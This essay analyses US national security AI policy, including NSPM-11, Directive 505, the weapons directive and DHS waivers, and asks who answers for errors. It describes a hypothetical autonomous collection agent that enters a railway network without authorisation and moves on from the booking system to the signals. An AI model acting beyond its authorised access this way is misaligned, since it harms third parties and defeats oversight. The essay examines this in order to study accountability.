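Other rules partly fill this gap. Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence activities, and the attorney general's guidelines under it limit collection whether a person or a machine carries it out, and some methods need a senior official's approval. But an approval rule works only if somebody knows that approval is needed. A human hacker knows when he is about to enter a protected system and can ask first, but an agent has to be built to stop and ask, which Directive 505 doesn't require.

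### What NSPM-11 changed

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It orders agencies to adopt AI faster and blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". It also rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. The published text omits the framework's lists of prohibited and high-impact uses and the rule about a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Other policies may still require a human in the loop, and NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex.

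Under the memorandum, commanders and heads of agencies "remain responsible and accountable" only for a particular set of obligations. Their agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and must respect civil liberties and the laws that protect Americans' privacy. A wrong forecast about a missile unit breaks none of these rules, so the analyst's responsibility for the bad draft still comes from Directive 505 and the ordinary analytic standards.

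NSPM-11 may be more useful for assigning responsibility for the break-in. Nobody authorised the agent to enter the railway's network, so the intrusion could count as unauthorised surveillance even if no American law forbids it. The head of the agency would then have to answer for it, though investigators would still have to find the person who approved or tested the agent.

The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This requirement suits an autonomous collector better than a right to reject recommendations, because people can monitor an agent even if it never makes recommendations. But it amounts to having a human on the loop, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face, so an intelligence service would still need a stricter rule for actions it can't undo.

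### No supplier may switch it off

Under NSPM-11, agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The government had raised the same worry in its dispute with Anthropic. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

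If a supplier can't stop or change a system during an operation, the agency can't blame the supplier for failing to do so. The supplier may still be responsible for a defect it knew about and didn't disclose.

An agency that runs a model on its own closed network loses an outside check and has to monitor the model's use itself. Anthropic discovered the GTG-1002 campaign because it could see how its customers used Claude. If the supplier of an agency's assistant discovers that a new version invents sources, it can warn the agency but can't withdraw the version on its own. The agency needs someone with the authority to withdraw it at any hour, and ideally a contract that obliges the supplier to telephone that person.

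The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, quickly criticised the memorandum in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accusing it of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. The criticism is strongest where a general promise has replaced a specific prohibition. The 2024 framework, for example, barred agencies from inferring someone's political identity from biometric data alone, and an auditor can check whether a system does that. A ban on "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance forbids only what some other rule forbids or no official has authorised. But NSPM-11 also orders a new governance policy, and nobody can judge how many safeguards have been removed without knowing what that policy contains.

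In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, were more positive. They found both strengths and shortcomings in the memorandum and suggested what Congress should do next. A Senate panel had already approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), though a panel's approval does not make them law.

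### The deadlines of September and October 2026

NSPM-11 set a deadline of 3 September for a revised Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, a governance policy for AI in national security systems, and the classified annex. A joint strategy for managing AI risks and standard methods for testing AI were due by 3 October. Public reporting up to early December does not establish that the agencies met either deadline. This lack of confirmation is only weak evidence that they missed them, because the annex is secret and the October documents had to go to White House officials for review before any publication.

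Pentagon Directive 3000.09 has the longest history. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). NSPM-11 ordered an update but did not cancel the 2023 version, so that version should apply until the Pentagon replaces it.

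The order to revise the directive in 90 days caused concern. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the directive as a relatively obscure document that had become central to an argument in Washington about using AI to drop bombs.

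Part of that argument is about definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wants to update the existing definitions but keep their basic structure. CSIS would extend them to some targeting software. That could bring a system like Maven under the directive, and perhaps a satellite that receives its commands from such software.

A satellite or unarmed drone that only gathers intelligence would still fall outside Directive 3000.09, which covers weapon systems. One of the directive's aims is to prevent "unintended engagements", or attacks that nobody meant to make. American policy has no equally prominent rule against unintended collection. This hardly matters for most photographs, but an unarmed drone on a rival's border can cause a crisis, and the officers who sent it would have no similar directive to follow.

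The Pentagon wants many more autonomous machines. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and will bring scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. According to the memo, if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". A single commander should make it easier to find out who approved a drone's design. The mission statement Vincent quotes covers building and sustaining unmanned systems but does not specify who must approve what they do on a flight.

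### Whether Directive 505 still works

The missing governance policy matters more to intelligence analysts than the weapons directive. Directive 505 requires agencies to follow a common risk framework that includes at least the restrictions and precautions in Biden's framework. Officials amended the directive after Trump took office to reflect his orders against diversity programmes, but the requirement remains.

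Lawyers could disagree about whether the restrictions still apply. On one reading, they became ODNI's own rules when Directive 505 adopted them, so they continue until ODNI changes them. On the other, they ended with the framework, because Trump rescinded NSM-25's "associated guidance" too. NSPM-11 gives the first reading some support. It directs agencies to revise their policies after the new guidance comes out, which suggests that existing policies stay in place until then.

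Directive 505 sets out the analyst's responsibility, her right to reject a draft, and the requirements for audits and for labels on AI-produced data without referring to the framework, so these apply whether or not the framework is still in force. It is unclear whether the framework's prohibitions and its precautions for high-impact uses still apply. An agency that wanted to send out unreviewed AI analysis could plausibly claim that it no longer had to test the system first, though it would still have to tell recipients that AI had produced the analysis unless an exception applied. ODNI could remove the doubt with a short notice. It said in April that all such directives were under review, and there is no public sign that it has since rewritten Directive 505.

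Under NSPM-11, the new policy should resemble the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which has its own intelligence offices, is a possible example of what that could mean. In September it revised its AI directive and adopted a definition of high-impact use that refers to those civilian rules. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the definition covers significant effects on matters such as civil rights, privacy, safety and critical infrastructure. The examples do not include "international norms", which Biden's framework listed. A national policy like this might protect an American whose data an agency analyses, but give less consideration to a foreign government that finds an agency's software in its railway.

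### Waivers and empty desks

Under the 2024 White House framework, an agency's chief AI officer could waive a precaution for a particular system for up to a year at a time. The officer had to give written reasons and tell the head of the department and the national security adviser within three days. Departments had to publish the number of waivers every year. The framework gave nobody the power to waive its prohibitions.

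The revised DHS directive goes further by letting the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including a ban on a particular use, after coordinating with relevant officials and documenting the reasons. The waiver must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that a rule with a built-in waiver is not a rule. He objects that waivers need no independent review, have no expiry date and don't have to be reported to Congress or the public.

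Bowman is right about the missing checks, particularly the lack of an expiry date, since someone has to justify a temporary waiver again when conditions change. The waiver does help accountability in one narrow sense, because one named official has to decide and write down why. That is better than an office quietly ignoring a prohibition, but it helps only if an inspector or a congressional committee eventually reads the document.

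DHS also kept its ban on relying solely on AI for arrests and searches, but clarified that support functions such as translation and transcription don't count as relying on it. This makes sense for routine work, since officers could otherwise hardly use machine translation. It is riskier when the translation is the main evidence. If software mistranslates "I'll collect the parcel" as "I'll collect the weapon", officers who search a house because of that sentence have made the decision themselves but based it on the software's error.

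Agencies also need staff to apply whatever rules they have. In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress, reported on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of them process surveillance or identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results of GAO's survey of one official from each project:

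- Six said that their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment.
- Four said that the project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. The principles are also only a memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the department had signalled that staff should implement them, but that they were not a formal instruction. The third answer is still worrying for autonomous systems, because a human on the loop can oversee them only if someone has arranged for it.

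The division that helps teach the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but by February 2026 it had filled only three of those posts. If three people divided their working year equally among 300 projects, each project would get a little over two days. That might be enough to explain the principles to a team, but not to check how a complicated agent behaves when a website blocks it.

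### Who can demand an answer

These documents all govern relations inside the government. NSPM-11 creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, and neither did Biden's framework. A traveller whom an AI system wrongly labels a threat could not sue an agency for breaking the framework's rules, though he might have a claim under the Constitution or a statute. The analyst, the official who approved the agent and the head of the agency answer mainly to their superiors, to inspectors and to Congress. These overseers can ask only about what the agency records and discloses.

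Britain relies more on outsiders. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister issues the intelligence services' warrants for interception and for hacking computers, and a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must normally approve each warrant before it takes effect. A separate tribunal hears complaints and can cancel warrants or award compensation. American judges also approve some surveillance, but much collection against foreigners abroad needs no judge's approval. Under the British system, investigators of the break-in could start by checking whether a warrant covered the railway's network. The warrant requirement alone would not have stopped the agent, which acted without seeking a warrant. A warrant also does not approve each step an agent takes. Unless the warrant specifies where the agent must stop, a judge who allows a service to enter the booking system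 may never learn that its agent went on to the signals.
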